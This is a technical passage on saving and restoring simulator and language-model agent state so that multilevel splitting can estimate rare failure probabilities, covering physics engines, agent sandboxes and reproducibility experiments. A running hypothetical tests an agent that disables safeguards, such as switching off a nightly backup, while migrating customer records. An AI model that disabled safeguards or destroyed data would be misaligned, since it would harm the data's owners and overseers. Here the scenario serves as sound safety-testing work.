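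`mj_setState` writes the saved numbers back but does not recompute contacts, sensor readings or other derived quantities, so ubi-coro's *Restoring the MuJoCo State*, a third-party tutorial, recommends always calling `mj_forward` afterwards. That call may overwrite the warm start, since Zhou and colleagues found that robosuite 1.4, a layer on top of MuJoCo, overwrites the warm start by recomputing the dynamics before each step. A tester who wants exact agreement should write the saved warm start back after the call.

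The tutorial also suggests checking a restore by reading the state again and comparing it with the saved array. This confirms that the saved values were restored, but cannot detect a variable missing from the array.

MuJoCo guarantees exact reproducibility only within a single version, so a snapshot stored during a long experiment may continue differently after an upgrade. The engine also raises a warning and resets to the initial configuration when positions or velocities become invalid or too large. A clone that resets this way is no longer continuing its episode. The tester's script should check for the warning, and the tester should decide beforehand how to count such runs.

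### PyBullet, PhysX and Genesis World

PyBullet, the Python interface to the Bullet physics engine, can save a snapshot in memory with `saveState` or on disk with `saveBullet`, and `restoreState` reads either. Erwin Coumans, Bullet's author, announced these functions in the forum thread *Saving and restoring full state*. *PyBullet Quickstart Guide* (Coumans and Bai, 2016) lists them separately from `saveWorld`, which writes an approximate copy of the scene as a script and is not meant for exact continuation. None of these functions covers the Python program that controls the robot, so here too the tester has to save the controller memory, policy and random generators separately.

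PhysX is the physics engine beneath NVIDIA's Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab. Isaac Lab's *Reproducibility and Determinism* describes identical results for scenes of rigid bodies and jointed robots, given the same hardware, software version and seeds, but gives no such guarantee for cloth or soft bodies. Identical results let a tester replay an episode from the start, but they do not imply that the tester can restore a state from the middle. The scene state that Isaac Lab can read and write includes poses, joint positions and velocities but omits the engine's contact data. Zhou and colleagues found that PhysX cannot restore a saved state exactly once bodies touch, so their tool always replays from the first step.

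Genesis World, a newer simulator for robots and soft materials, can save its state in a light or a complete form, and its *Checkpoints and simulation state* lists what each contains. The light form, `get_state`, holds positions, velocities and a few other fields for each type of material. It leaves out contacts and the warm start, and restoring it resets the simulated time to zero. The complete form, a checkpoint, holds everything a step reads from the previous one, including control inputs, contacts, the constraint solution, the warm start and the time. According to the developers, a simulation restored from a checkpoint continues bit for bit as the original did.

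Restoring a light snapshot with `reset` also makes that snapshot the scene's new initial state. If the script later calls a plain `reset` to begin a fresh episode, that episode starts at the level crossing. The first factor of the product would then be close to 1, however rarely an episode from the original starting state reaches that level, and this could ruin the splitting estimate. To avoid this, the script must keep the original starting state and pass it to `reset` for every fresh episode.

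A checkpoint is the better choice for splitting, but restoring one restarts the sensors. A sensor that delays or averages its readings may lose its earlier readings, so the tester should check whether the policy depends on such a sensor. A checkpoint also restores every environment in a parallel batch, while the light form can restore selected ones.

Genesis World can also write a frame at every step of a run and return to any frame later. This suits adaptive splitting, which copies from finished runs. In exact mode, the simulation resumes from any frame as it originally ran. The simulator uses this mode by default for frames of up to 4 mebibytes and limits the file to 2 gibibytes, which is enough for 512 frames of the largest size before compression. For larger frames, it switches to a minimal mode that recomputes the data it left out, and the results may differ in the last digits. Recording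 every step exactly slows large batches considerably.

### Atari games, CARLA and simulators written in JAX

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) runs Atari games as tests for agents. Its `cloneState` function copies the emulated console, and `restoreState` returns to the copy. A programmer asking *how to restore previous state to gym environment* wanted these functions for tree search, which tries several continuations from the same position.

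By default the copy leaves out ALE's random generator, but an option includes it. Older versions include it through a separate function, `cloneSystemState`. Including the generator lets a tester interrupt a run and resume it unchanged, but splitting needs the copy without it so that clones don't repeat their parent's run.

If the copy leaves out the generator, clones that run one after another in the same process get different random numbers, because they draw on successive parts of the generator's stream. But if the tester starts ten processes with the same seed and restores the copy in each, all ten will draw the same numbers. ALE reads its seed when it loads a game, so the tester needs to load the game with a new seed before restoring the copy.

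ALE's *Environment Specifications* strongly encourages researchers to use the default level of randomness. At this setting, current versions sometimes repeat the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The previous action is therefore part of the state, and a careful tester checks that restoring a snapshot also restores that action. The frame stack and the step limit are usually kept in wrappers around ALE, so its snapshots don't include them.

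The recorder in CARLA, a driving simulator, logs the movements of vehicles and pedestrians and the states of traffic lights, but this is not a full snapshot. Playback moves the vehicles along the logged paths instead of letting their original controllers drive them. When playback stops partway, CARLA's autopilot takes over the vehicles and the pedestrians stand still, so the original episode doesn't continue. A tester can place vehicles at saved positions and set their velocities, but this doesn't restore the physics engine's contacts or the other drivers' plans.

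CARLA also has an object called a world snapshot, which a program can read but not restore. Stepanov and Novikov likewise use "snapshot" for a copy meant for inspection, and they call a copy that can continue a run a "checkpoint". A tester therefore can't reliably tell from a function's name whether it is useful for splitting. CARLA's synchronous mode makes the simulator wait for the tester's program before each step. This prevents a slow agent from losing simulated time and helps with replay, but it doesn't save the simulation's state.

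Simulators written in JAX, a library for numerical programs on graphics processors, avoid much of this difficulty. Brax and MJX, the JAX version of MuJoCo, keep the changing state in a structure of arrays. The step function takes that structure and returns a new one without altering the old, so a tester can clone a run by copying its arrays. If 100 runs in a batch of 1,000 have crossed a level, the tester can fill the whole batch with their clones by selecting rows from the arrays.

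JAX programs also pass their random state explicitly, as a value called a key. Environments often store the key with the rest of the simulation state, so copying the state copies the key too. The tester must replace the key in every copy, along with the key used to sample the policy's actions. MJX users sometimes cap the solver's iterations, and the copied arrays must then include the warm start.

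| Simulator and function | Saves | Leaves out | Source of new randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE, `cloneState` by default | Emulated console | Generator, wrappers, policy | New seed before the restore |
| ALE, `cloneState` with generator | Emulated console and generator | Wrappers, policy | None: clones repeat the saved stream |
| MuJoCo, integration state | All inputs to the next step, including the warm start | Changes to the model, sleep, outside controllers, policy | Tester's own generators |
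| PyBullet, `saveState` | Physics state, in memory | Control program, policy | Tester's own generators |
| Isaac Lab, scene state | Poses, joint positions, velocities | PhysX contact data, policy | New seeds for environment and policy |
| Genesis World, `get_state` | Positions, velocities, some material fields | Contacts, warm start, time, policy | Tester's own generators |
| Genesis World, checkpoint | Everything a step reads from the last | Sensor history, policy | Tester's own generators |
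| CARLA, recorder | Log of movements and traffic lights | Physics internals, drivers' plans, tested agent | Not applicable: no full restore |
| Brax and MJX | Every array in the state structure | Anything the script keeps elsewhere | New key for each clone |

### Branching a recurrent policy that samples its actions

With a recurrent policy in MuJoCo that draws each action at random, the tester can proceed as follows.

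1. Set up separate generators for the disturbances and for the policy's sampling, and give every run and clone seeds that no other run has used. Stepanov and Novikov also keep the randomness of execution apart, such as the random waiting time before a program retries a failed request, so that a retry doesn't shift the other streams.
2. Compute the level function after each complete action, once the physics has advanced and before the policy receives the next observation. One action can span tens of physics steps, and a snapshot taken partway through would also need the unfinished part of the action.
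3. At the first such point above the level, copy the integration state, or the whole of `mjData` if bodies can sleep. Add altered model values, controller memory, step counters, current noise values, the policy's recurrent state, any frame stack and any actions still waiting. Store copies of the numbers, because a Python variable that merely points to the simulator's array will change as the run continues.
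4. For each clone, write all of this into a separate `mjData`. Call `mj_forward`, write the warm start back, and switch both generators to new seeds.
5. Give the policy its next observation once, let it update its memory, and draw an action from the new stream. A script that presents the same observation twice, once before saving and once after restoring, puts the clone's memory one update ahead of its parent's.

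A tester may also save a snapshot after the policy has chosen its action. The action is then part of the state, and all the clones begin by carrying it out. The estimate is still unbiased, but the clones take one step longer to separate.

Before relying on the procedure, the tester should also save the positions of the random number generators and restore a few snapshots with the old streams. In a deterministic setup, each clone must repeat its parent's trajectory exactly. Any difference means that something is missing from the snapshot or was changed by the restore. If the tester restores immediately in the same process, the test can easily pass by accident, because a forgotten friction value or controller sum may still be in memory. Running an episode with different conditions before restoring, or restoring in a new process, removes these leftover values.

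## Experiments on whether physics and driving simulators repeat themselves

An experiment can test whether a simulator always produces the same trajectory from the same start, seeds and inputs, which a tester needs for replay. It can also test whether a run restored from a snapshot continues as it would have without the interruption. Most published experiments cover only the first property, but Zhou and colleagues measured both.

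### Driving simulators and late messages

Many driving simulators run on game engines, whose developers care more about smooth graphics than exact repetition. In *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) reviewed why game engines can give different results when the same scene is run again. They also ran the same scenes many times in CARLA, which uses the Unreal game engine. Repeated runs stayed close together unless there was a collision or the computer was heavily loaded.

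A test is flaky if it passes on one run and fails on the next although nobody has changed anything. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2024) found that flaky tests were common in five test setups on two open-source simulators, and that flakiness significantly affects automated searches for dangerous scenarios. Such a search keeps the scenarios that looked worst, and some of those looked bad only by chance.

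Flakiness doesn't invalidate a failure probability, which then includes the simulator's own noise. But a tester can't count on reproducing a particular crash by rerunning the scenario.

One source of this noise is the timing of messages between simulator and agent. Suppose the simulator advances in steps of 50 milliseconds without waiting for the agent, which takes between 40 and 60 milliseconds to answer. The braking command then takes effect one step later in some runs than in others. At 30 metres per second, the car travels another 1.5 metres during that step, which may determine whether it crashes. Synchronous mode removes this source of noise by making the simulator wait for the agent.

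Late messages always prevent replay. In a restored branch, they are harmless noise if the delays have the same distribution as in an uninterrupted run, but splitting can easily change that distribution. For example, if a tester runs four initial episodes at once and then 20 clones at once on the same computer, every agent slows down. In the later stages, the tester is then measuring a slower and probably more dangerous agent than in the first. If synchronous mode isn't available, the tester should keep the load the same in every stage.

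### Rounding on graphics processors

Simulators store positions and forces as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order in which its terms are added. In single precision, which has about seven digits, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 is 1 if the computer subtracts first, but 0 if it adds first, because the 1 is lost in rounding. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum across many threads, which can finish in a different order each time. Unless the program fixes the order of addition, two runs may differ in the last digit.

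*GPUSimBench* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured the combined effect of such differences in seven simulators that run many environments in parallel. In the test, a steel ball rolls down a slope into a stack of 27 wooden cubes with 2-centimetre edges. Each simulator did ten runs, and each run contained 16 identical copies of the scene, with fixed seeds and no deliberate randomness. The researchers recorded the cubes' positions after five seconds. To compare two environments, they paired each cube in one with a cube in the other to minimise the average distance within pairs. They compared whole runs the same way, after pooling the cubes from all 16 environments.

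| Simulator | Distance between environments in one run (cm) | Distance between runs (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis World | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MJX | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Isaac Lab | 4.21 | 0.00 |
| ManiSkill, which also uses PhysX | 4.76 | 0.00 |
| MuJoCo Playground, a set of tasks for MuJoCo in JAX | 0.00 | 1.39 |
| MuJoCo Warp, a GPU version of MuJoCo | 4.55 | 2.15 |
| Madrona, with its own physics | 32.53 | 11.47 |

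Madrona's figures reveal little about rounding, because its cubes met too little friction and slid far across the floor. In Isaac Lab and ManiSkill, identical scenes in the same run ended about two cube widths apart, yet the pooled result was the same in all ten runs. Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences between scenes to the order of execution on the GPU, but they did not test this explanation. It fits Isaac Lab and ManiSkill poorly, because an order that varied from run to run should also have changed the pooled result.

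A difference that stays fixed for each environment is more plausible. For example, Isaac Lab places its environments side by side in one world, and the same calculation rounds differently at different coordinates. If this is the cause, a tester who replays an episode in Isaac Lab has to return it to its original place in the batch. The experiment can't confirm that doing so is enough, because it pooled the cubes, and the pooled results would look the same if two environments had exchanged theirs.

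Rounding error is usually harmless noise for restored clones, because it affects an uninterrupted run in the same way and nothing suggests that it makes failure more likely. If the error depends only on a clone's place in the batch, it acts like a fixed seed, but the clones' new random disturbances will usually have a much larger effect.

MuJoCo Warp and MuJoCo Playground gave a different result when run a second time from the same start, so replay is unreliable in them, at least for scenes with this much contact. Genesis World and MJX repeated their results to within the reported hundredth of a centimetre, which doesn't establish bit-for-bit agreement. These runs didn't test Genesis World's claim about checkpoints, because none of them restarted from one. All the figures come from one contact scene on one model of graphics card, and other drivers or versions may behave differently.

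### How contact enlarges a rounding error

A difference in the last digit matters only if it grows. In *PhysLDM*, Zhang, Xu and Pan (2026) tracked this growth in a GPU solver for soft bodies. Five times on the same GPU, they simulated dropping a soft tennis racket onto the ground, using byte-identical input files.

After the first step, the five runs differed by at most 0.02 millimetres. Just before impact, the largest difference was 3% of the racket's size, mostly in the strings, and the centres of mass were still less than a millimetre apart. The racket then hit the ground, and by the end of the simulation, about a second after the release, its pose differed visibly between runs. Depending on the pair compared, the point that differed most was displaced by 10% to 51% of the racket's size, up to 442 millimetres.

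Differences grow when the racket hits the ground, because a tiny difference can decide which corner touches first and so change the bounce. If each contact makes a difference ten times as large, six contacts turn a micrometre into a metre. More precise arithmetic would delay this but not prevent it, since a starting error a million times smaller would need only six more contacts to grow as large. Dynamics that amplify small differences in this way are called chaotic.

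To separate the growth of the differences from its cause, the researchers replaced the rounding noise with a deliberate rotation of the racket before the drop, between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻² radians. The smallest rotation moves the end of a one-metre object by about ten nanometres, and the largest by about a centimetre. The final poses differed by similar amounts whatever the size of the rotation. The racket has several resting poses, and any disturbance can change which one it reaches.

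After a few contacts, a trajectory restored with a nanometre error is as far from the original as one restored with a centimetre error. If the solver doesn't repeat itself, a tester therefore can't judge the quality of a snapshot by the size of the final difference, and has to compare how often each outcome occurs. Zhang and colleagues did not count the resting poses, so their experiment doesn't show whether the larger rotations changed the probability of each pose.

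The racket was an unusually sensitive object. The researchers also ran 300 other scenes twice each, all with a single soft object dropped onto the ground. The median difference between the two runs at the end was 1 millimetre. In 23.7% of the scenes, the two runs ended more than 1% of the object's size apart, and in 7.7%, more than 5%. These shares are lower limits, because two runs of a chaotic scene can agree by chance. In every scene that diverged, the runs did so after the object touched the ground.

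Chaos magnifies differences between runs but doesn't create them, so a chaotic scene still replays exactly in a simulator that repeats exactly. In other simulators, chaos makes replay useless after the first few contacts. Its effect on a restored branch depends on the original error. If the error is random rounding, the clone is probably another fair draw from the same distribution. If a missing friction value or a lost contact force pushes every clone the same way, the error persists as a bias. The tester also can't rely on solver noise to separate clones, because two runs ended in almost the same place in about three quarters of the scenes.

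### A MuJoCo experiment with an unknown source of variation

*Bounded-Fidelity Sim-as-Demo-Stage* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) reports far less repeatability for MuJoCo running on an ordinary processor. A simulated arm follows a script that picks up a cup, carries it and puts it on a tray. Software around the arm checks each command and writes a log, and the researchers compared the logs of repeated runs. Their "divergence rate" is the share of runs whose log differs from the most common one.

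With a physical grasp, in which friction holds the cup, 1,000 runs with the same seed gave 584 different logs. The most common log appeared in only seven runs, so the divergence rate was 0.993. When the program instead attached the cup to the gripper and moved the two together, all 1,000 logs were identical. The researchers conclude that MuJoCo's contact solver causes the variation. They then repeated the physical grasp 200 times at each of four time steps, from 1 to 10 milliseconds. The divergence rate was 0.985 at all four, which they take as evidence that the solver's structure causes the variation.

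A simpler explanation for the four equal figures is that they mainly reflect the number of runs. A rate of 0.985 means that the most common log occurred in three of the 200 runs. If each run produced one of about 840 equally likely logs, the most common log would usually occur three times in 200 runs. In 1,000 runs, it would typically occur five to seven times, and there would be about 584 different logs. The figures would look the same whether the variation came from contact or from an unseeded random number in the program.

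The cause of the variation between runs is unknown. The experiment compared only logs, so it can't show the step at which two trajectories first diverged. MuJoCo's developers describe the engine as deterministic, but the variation could have come from a warm start left over from the previous run, commands timed by the computer's clock, or random numbers from outside the engine. A check on a second computer covered only the attached cup. Timing noise would probably be harmless for splitting, but the snapshot would have to include any random shift in the cup's starting position.

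Zhou and colleagues provide the better evidence on MuJoCo. They replayed 400 episodes of LIBERO, a benchmark in which a robot arm handles household objects. All 400 replays matched the recordings in every digit over 1.88 million physics steps, with frequent grasping and placing. Contact in MuJoCo therefore does not prevent exact repetition, provided that the tester reproduces every input.

### Exact replay and inexact restores

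Zhou and colleagues obtained that result with SimuGuard, a tool they published in October 2026 for checking whether simulators cause some of the failures that benchmarks attribute to robot policies. It records the motor commands and the positions and velocities of all bodies at every physics step. To replay an episode, it rebuilds the scene in a new process and applies the recorded commands from the first step, without running the policy again.

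| Test | Engine | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin, failed episodes, new process | PhysX | 96 of 96 exact |
| RoboTwin, on another computer | PhysX | 25 of 25 exact |
| RoboDojo, rebuilt scene | PhysX on a GPU | 13 of 13 exact |
| LIBERO, whole episodes | MuJoCo | 400 of 400 exact |
| LIBERO, without the recorded warm starts | MuJoCo | 0 of 33 exact |
| State restored during contact, SAPIEN | PhysX | Millimetres to centimetres apart |
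| State restored during contact, Isaac Sim | PhysX | 0.2 to 1 millimetre apart after 500 steps |

RoboTwin and RoboDojo are further benchmarks of manipulation tasks, and RoboTwin uses the SAPIEN simulator. Three replays of one RoboTwin task did diverge from their recordings, and the researchers left them out of their counts.

The benchmarks' own code made exact replay harder than the engines did. In RoboCasa, another benchmark on MuJoCo, a kitchen fixture sets the angle of its door directly between two physics steps, so the motor commands alone don't determine the trajectory. LIBERO runs on robosuite, which overwrites the warm start, and this is why the table shows 0 of 33. LIBERO also places its fixtures with an unseeded random generator, so Zhou and colleagues had to write the recorded positions back before each replay.

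These three behaviours affect a restored branch differently. The code that moves the door runs again in every clone, so it does no harm if the snapshot includes any state the code keeps. A changed warm start usually alters only the last digits. The unseeded generator is dangerous because it puts the fixtures in new places if a tester rebuilds the scene before restoring the robot and the objects. The clone then continues in a different kitchen from its parent's.

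Repeating the whole test, including the policy, was much less reliable than replaying the recorded commands. The LingBot-VA policy tried to put a can into a basket in three series of tests. Of the 37 starting seeds, 15 led to success in some series and failure in others. At least part of this variation may come from the policy, which uses random numbers to choose its actions. To return to a particular moment, a tester therefore needs the recorded commands, not just the scene's seed.

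Restored states reproduced the original runs less accurately than replays did because they lacked PhysX's contact data. Zhou and colleagues give only the ranges in the table, not the number of states they tried. They also did not measure whether restored runs succeed or fail more often, which is what matters for splitting. A difference of a millimetre is negligible for a walking robot but may determine whether a gripper can hold a can by its rim.

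Another of their experiments shows that losing the contact data can change outcomes in one direction. In some episodes, PhysX wrongly reported a deep overlap between a can and its basket and threw the can out. The researchers went back to the moment just before this, read the can's position, and wrote the same position back, which made the engine discard its stored contact data for the can. In six of nine episodes, the false overlap and the ejection no longer occurred.

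A restore would discard the same data. If a tester took snapshots shortly before such ejections, many of the restored clones would not fail where uninterrupted runs do, and the estimated failure probability would be too low for the simulator as it stands. Nine episodes are too few to determine how large the bias would be, and these ejections are a special kind of failure, but they show that missing contact data can do more than add noise.

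### Failures that the simulator causes

The ejections were common. Zhou and colleagues tested LingBot-VA on all 50 RoboTwin tasks and examined every failure for contact artifacts, their term for an object suddenly moving faster than the robot's push or gravity can explain. Artifacts appeared in 40 of 44 failures on five tasks that involve putting an object into a container or stacking bowls, and in 12 of 146 failures on the other 45 tasks. A second policy, HyVLA, showed the same pattern, with artifacts in 6 of 10 failures on the five tasks and in none of 38 on six others.

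In one episode, the robot had put the can into the basket and let go. Within one 4-millisecond step, the can's speed rose from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, and it flew out of the basket. The benchmark recorded the episode as a failure of the policy.

The researchers traced the cause to a fixed size limit in PhysX. To find the distance between two objects, the engine approximates them by small convex pieces and uses triangles to search for the closest points. It skips triangles below a limit that, in version 5.3.1, does not depend on the size of the objects. A right triangle with legs of 1.8 centimetres falls below this limit. Near a thin wall, the search can then stop too early and return the wrong side of a piece. The engine calculates that the can is about 2 centimetres inside the wall and pushes it out within one step. Moving the can 21.5 millimetres, the median overlap, in 4 milliseconds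 requires a speed of 5.4 metres per second.

An artifact in a failed episode did not always cause the failure. Zhou and colleagues replayed the 40 failures and limited the speed at which PhysX could separate the object from its container around the time of the ejection. 21 of the 40 then succeeded. The change also turned 10 of 19 successes with an artifact into failures, since a can that flies up sometimes lands back in the basket. The success rate on the five tasks rose only from 83.1% to 87.3%.

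Repairing the engine had a larger effect. The researchers replaced the limit with the much smaller one that PhysX has used since version 5.4.0, then ran both policies again. LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, compared with 89 in the unrepaired engine, so its failure rate fell from 11% to 2%, although the samples are small. HyVLA's successes rose from 269 to 290 out of 300. On 39 other tasks, LingBot-VA's success rate barely changed. A tester who uses SAPIEN should check which version of PhysX it contains, because releases as late as 3.0.3 still include PhysX 5.3.1.

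In a search for rare failures, simulator artifacts cause a larger share of the failures as the agent improves. If an artifact throws an object out in one episode in 10,000 and the agent itself fails in one in a million, the artifact causes about 99% of the failures. Splitting would correctly estimate the total probability of failure in that simulator, but this would be about 100 times the agent's own failure rate.

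Multilevel splitting also handles ejections poorly. An object that moves at 22 metres per second covers 9 centimetres in a step, so it can pass several levels at once from a state that looked safe. The intermediate levels then don't help identify runs that are close to an ejection, and this part of the estimate may be hardly more precise than with crude Monte Carlo. A tester can avoid the confusion by recording every physics step of the runs that fail and counting ejections separately.

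Automatic detection can only select cases for a person to check. Engineers watched 40 clips that SimuGuard had flagged in the can task and judged 37 physically implausible. On two other benchmarks, fewer than a third of the flagged cases that people checked were real artifacts. The tool rarely missed an artifact on those benchmarks, where people checked 200 episodes it had not flagged and found one.

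The artifacts also affected which starting states were used. RoboTwin tests a policy only on seeds where its own scripted demonstration succeeds. In the can task it skipped 22 seeds because the demonstration failed, and in 16 of those an ejection had occurred during the demonstration. A failure probability from this benchmark therefore applies only to starting states that were selected partly by the engine's errors.

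MuJoCo produced far fewer artifacts, in 2 of 400 LIBERO episodes and 5 of 300 RoboCasa episodes, none of them faster than 1.6 metres per second. MuJoCo treats contact as slightly soft and removes an overlap over several steps. In a direct comparison of the engines, the can was placed at 300 positions in the basket, most of them with a real overlap. PhysX with RoboTwin's settings threw it out in 91% of cases and MuJoCo with its default settings in 5%. Making MuJoCo's contacts harder, so that an overlap disappeared more quickly, raised its share to 42%.

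The same experiment suggests how accurate a restored position has to be. When Zhou and colleagues pressed the can into the floor of the basket by up to 10 millimetres, PhysX pushed it out at 0.04 metres per second. From a depth of 20 millimetres, the can came out at 4.2 metres per second. In this scene, a restore error of 1 millimetre would not by itself eject the can, but an error of 20 millimetres could immediately turn a harmless clone into a failure.

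## Experiments on saving and restoring language-model agents

A language-model agent that works at a computer runs commands, edits files and calls remote services. Its state is spread across different programs, often on machines that belong to different companies, so no single simulator holds all of it. During 2026, several groups built or tested snapshot tools for such agents, mostly to search for solutions to programming tasks or to train models, but their measurements are also relevant to splitting.

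### The state of an agent at work

Suppose an agent is moving a company's customer records to a new database. Failure means destroying the only copy of the records, and the level function counts the safeguards the agent has disabled. The tester wants to copy the episode just after the agent switches off the nightly backup.

The language model keeps no memory between calls, so at every turn a program called the harness sends it the conversation, which consists of the task, the agent's earlier messages and the output of its commands. The model replies with text that may contain tool calls, which are commands for the harness to carry out. The conversation is easy to copy, but the snapshot must contain the exact version that the harness would send next. When a conversation grows too long, some harnesses replace its older part with a summary. A clone needs its parent's summary, because a new one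 might leave out a warning that the parent's summary includes.

The snapshot also needs the running processes and the files, including any packages the agent installed outside the project folder. The database server, for example, may hold records in memory that it has not yet written to disk. The files and processes must come from the same moment. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that a process left running after the files are rolled back still has in memory contents that no longer exist on disk.

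Random numbers come from at least two places. Local programs use them, for instance, to make a simulated tool fail occasionally, and the model server uses them to draw each token (a word or part of a word) of a reply. The rest of the state is outside the tester's computer and includes the state of the cloud service that stores the backups and that of the model server, whose load can affect its replies.

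The natural time to take a snapshot is between turns. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *SPROUT* that within a turn the model has already committed to all its tool calls, so no conversation matches a half-executed turn.

### Identical snapshots with different continuations

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tested whether snapshots with identical contents lead to identical continuations. They argue that anyone who blames an agent's failure on an event in its history should return to that moment, change the event and run the agent again. This works only if the restore is sound, but none of the earlier methods they reviewed came with a measured rate of agreement between restored and original runs.

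The experiments used AgentCE-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent fills hidden slots in a grid by calling tools, with custom snapshot software. The 24 chosen states covered six subject areas, two task sizes and two points in the run. Instead of a language model, a fixed script supplied with the right answers completed each task, with up to ten attempts per slot. The only randomness came from the tool calls, each of which failed with probability 0.05 in one series and 0.20 in the other.

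The researchers compared snapshots by computing a hash of each one, a short fingerprint that changes when the data change. As a check, they made 45 alterations to single fields, and the hash changed every time. With the random tool failures switched off, they restored five copies of every snapshot they tried, and the five copies always had the same hash. They then switched the failures on and counted how many of the 24 states gave different continuations.

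| Comparison | Failure rate 0.05 | Failure rate 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Two fresh runs with the same seed | 0 | 0 |
| Live run and a state rebuilt by repeating the recorded steps | 0 | 0 |
| Live run and a restored snapshot, both processes with the same seed | 9 | 20 |
| Five restored clones with that seed, compared with one another | 0 | 0 |
| Live run and a restored snapshot that includes the stream position | 0 | 0 |
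| Five restored clones without seeds, compared with one another | 17 | 22 |

The environment draws every tool failure from one random stream shared by the whole process. The live run had already used part of that stream by the time of the snapshot, but the snapshot did not record how much. A new process with the same seed started the stream from the beginning, so all five clones got the failures from its start, while the live run continued from the middle. The hash could not detect this difference because it covered only the snapshot's contents.

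The restored runs differed from the live run about as often as expected if they had used independent streams. They differed in 0.38 and 0.83 of states, compared with the 0.45 and 0.84 that Pakhomov and Nijkamp calculated for independent streams. In the remaining states, the two continuations matched by chance, which happens easily when they average only seven or eight tool calls.

Final grades matched in every comparison because the script repeated failed calls until they succeeded, so comparing only final grades would have missed the fault. For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether the fault changes the probability of failure. The researchers also did not test an agent driven by a model.

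They also did not consider splitting, so the consequences for splitting have to be inferred. A clone used in splitting need not repeat the live run, so the divergences are not a fault. Restoring the stream position removed them, but doing so in splitting would make the clones useless. The perfect agreement among the five clones is more worrying. Because they share a seed and the policy is deterministic, running all five gives no more information than running one.

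The row without seeds comes closest to what splitting needs. Its clones disagreed with one another in 17 and 22 states, compared with the 17.4 and 23.6 that the researchers' formula gives for five independent streams. Clones that share a seed for tool failures would also diverge if the language model samples its replies, but they would remain correlated.

The benchmark's own program uses one fixed seed for everything. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp kept that seed, the 24 states produced only four distinct live runs. A tester who counted the 24 states as independent episodes would greatly overestimate the precision of the result.

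In a second environment, AppWorld, which imitates everyday apps, restoring a saved state at first had no effect. The researchers copied the saved database files back, but the program kept using an old version in memory and reported no error. They found the problem only by comparing fingerprints. After they reset the version in memory, all 25 restored copies continued identically. In splitting, a restore that failed silently like this would start each clone where the previous run had ended, possibly with the records already destroyed.

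### Copying files, processes or the whole machine

Agents usually run in a sandbox, a closed environment that protects the rest of the computer. The sandbox may be a container, a group of processes that has its own view of the files but shares the operating system's kernel with other containers. It may also be a virtual machine, which has its own kernel. Docker's command for saving a container records its files but not its processes. CRIU, a Linux tool, saves running processes. A snapshot of a virtual machine's memory includes both its processes and its kernel.

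Dong and colleagues compared their sandbox, DeltaBox, with five other arrangements. They used recorded searches on SWE-bench, a collection of real programming problems. Each search saved about 26 states and restored about 28.

| Method | What it copies | Mean time to save (ms) | Mean time to restore (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | Task files and agent process | 11 | 1.9 |
| CRIU with copied files | Task files and agent process | 568 | 610 |
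| E2B | Whole virtual machine | 1,072 | 425 |
| CubeSandbox | Whole virtual machine | 840 | 644 |
| Firecracker memory snapshot with separate disk snapshot | Whole virtual machine | 648 | 2,568 |
| Copied files with repeated commands | Files only; commands rebuild the process | 313, once per search | 14,221 |

DeltaBox is fast because it copies only what has changed. In these searches, an average step changed 12% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the files. DeltaBox saves the files by freezing the current layer of changes and putting an empty one on top. It saves the agent by making a frozen duplicate of the process, which shares its memory with the original until one of them writes to it. This happens while the agent waits for the model's reply, so the save causes no delay. If DeltaBox has discarded the duplicate to free memory, it restores the process from disk in about 9 milliseconds.

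These times come from the developers' own tests on one server. The six-stage example with 1,000 runs per stage needs 5,000 restores, which would take about 9 seconds in total with DeltaBox, 35 minutes with E2B and 20 hours with repeated commands. The differences in the table matter less for splitting than they appear to, because each clone runs for many turns after it is restored, and a single model reply can take seconds. Saving and restoring took 41.5% of E2B's running time in the searches, but those searches restored a state after nearly every step. Adaptive splitting is closer to those searches, because it may save a state at every new maximum.

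The state that a method does not restore matters more. DeltaBox runs many branches inside one virtual machine, where they share the kernel, the network proxy and every file outside the task's folder. A rollback changes none of these. In the database example, the nightly backup schedule would probably be a system file outside that folder. If one run switched the backup off, it would stay off for all later runs in the same machine, including fresh episodes. The estimated probability of reaching the first level would then be far too high. A slower snapshot of the entire virtual machine is safer for failures that can involve the whole computer.

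Memory snapshots have the opposite problem with random numbers from the one Pakhomov and Nijkamp found. A snapshot includes the state of every random number generator in the saved processes, so a tester must set new seeds inside the restored processes, which takes more work than starting a new process with a new seed.

In SPROUT, Liu and colleagues run each attempt in its own virtual machine. After every turn they save the whole disk and the matching conversation, but not the memory. To restore a state, the software starts a new virtual machine from the saved disk. The harness waits for each command to finish and forbids background processes, so no program the agent started is still running when a turn ends. The disk and the conversation are therefore enough to restore the state, except for anything the agent keeps in a memory-based folder. The researchers report the tokens and training time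 that the method saves, but not how long a save or a restore takes.

The rule also limits which agents a tester can examine this way. The agent in the example could not leave a database server running while it copies the records. If the deployed agent can start background processes and the tested agent cannot, splitting estimates the failure rate of the restricted agent.

### Remote services

Restoring one of these snapshots does not undo what an agent has done on someone else's computer. Dong and colleagues repeat harmless requests, such as downloading a package, after a restore. Undoing changes to a remote database requires the service's cooperation.

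*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends snapshots to such services. It saves local processes with CRIU and local files with a file system that can save its state without copying. A proxy between the agent and the remote service records how to undo each request. For instance, it stores database rows before a command deletes them. To roll back, Planarian applies the undo actions in reverse order and then restores the local state. The prototype handles SQL database commands. In 50 database tasks with a snapshot after every request, it added 3% to the completion time.

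An undo log can return a service to an earlier state but cannot hold several versions at once. Guo and colleagues therefore bar forked copies of the agent from any service that offers nothing better than an undo log. Parallel clones need a database that can branch, such as Neon or Dolt. With an undo log, a tester could still run the clones one after another, restoring the earlier state before each run. This suits the form of fixed splitting that follows one copy to its end before starting the next.

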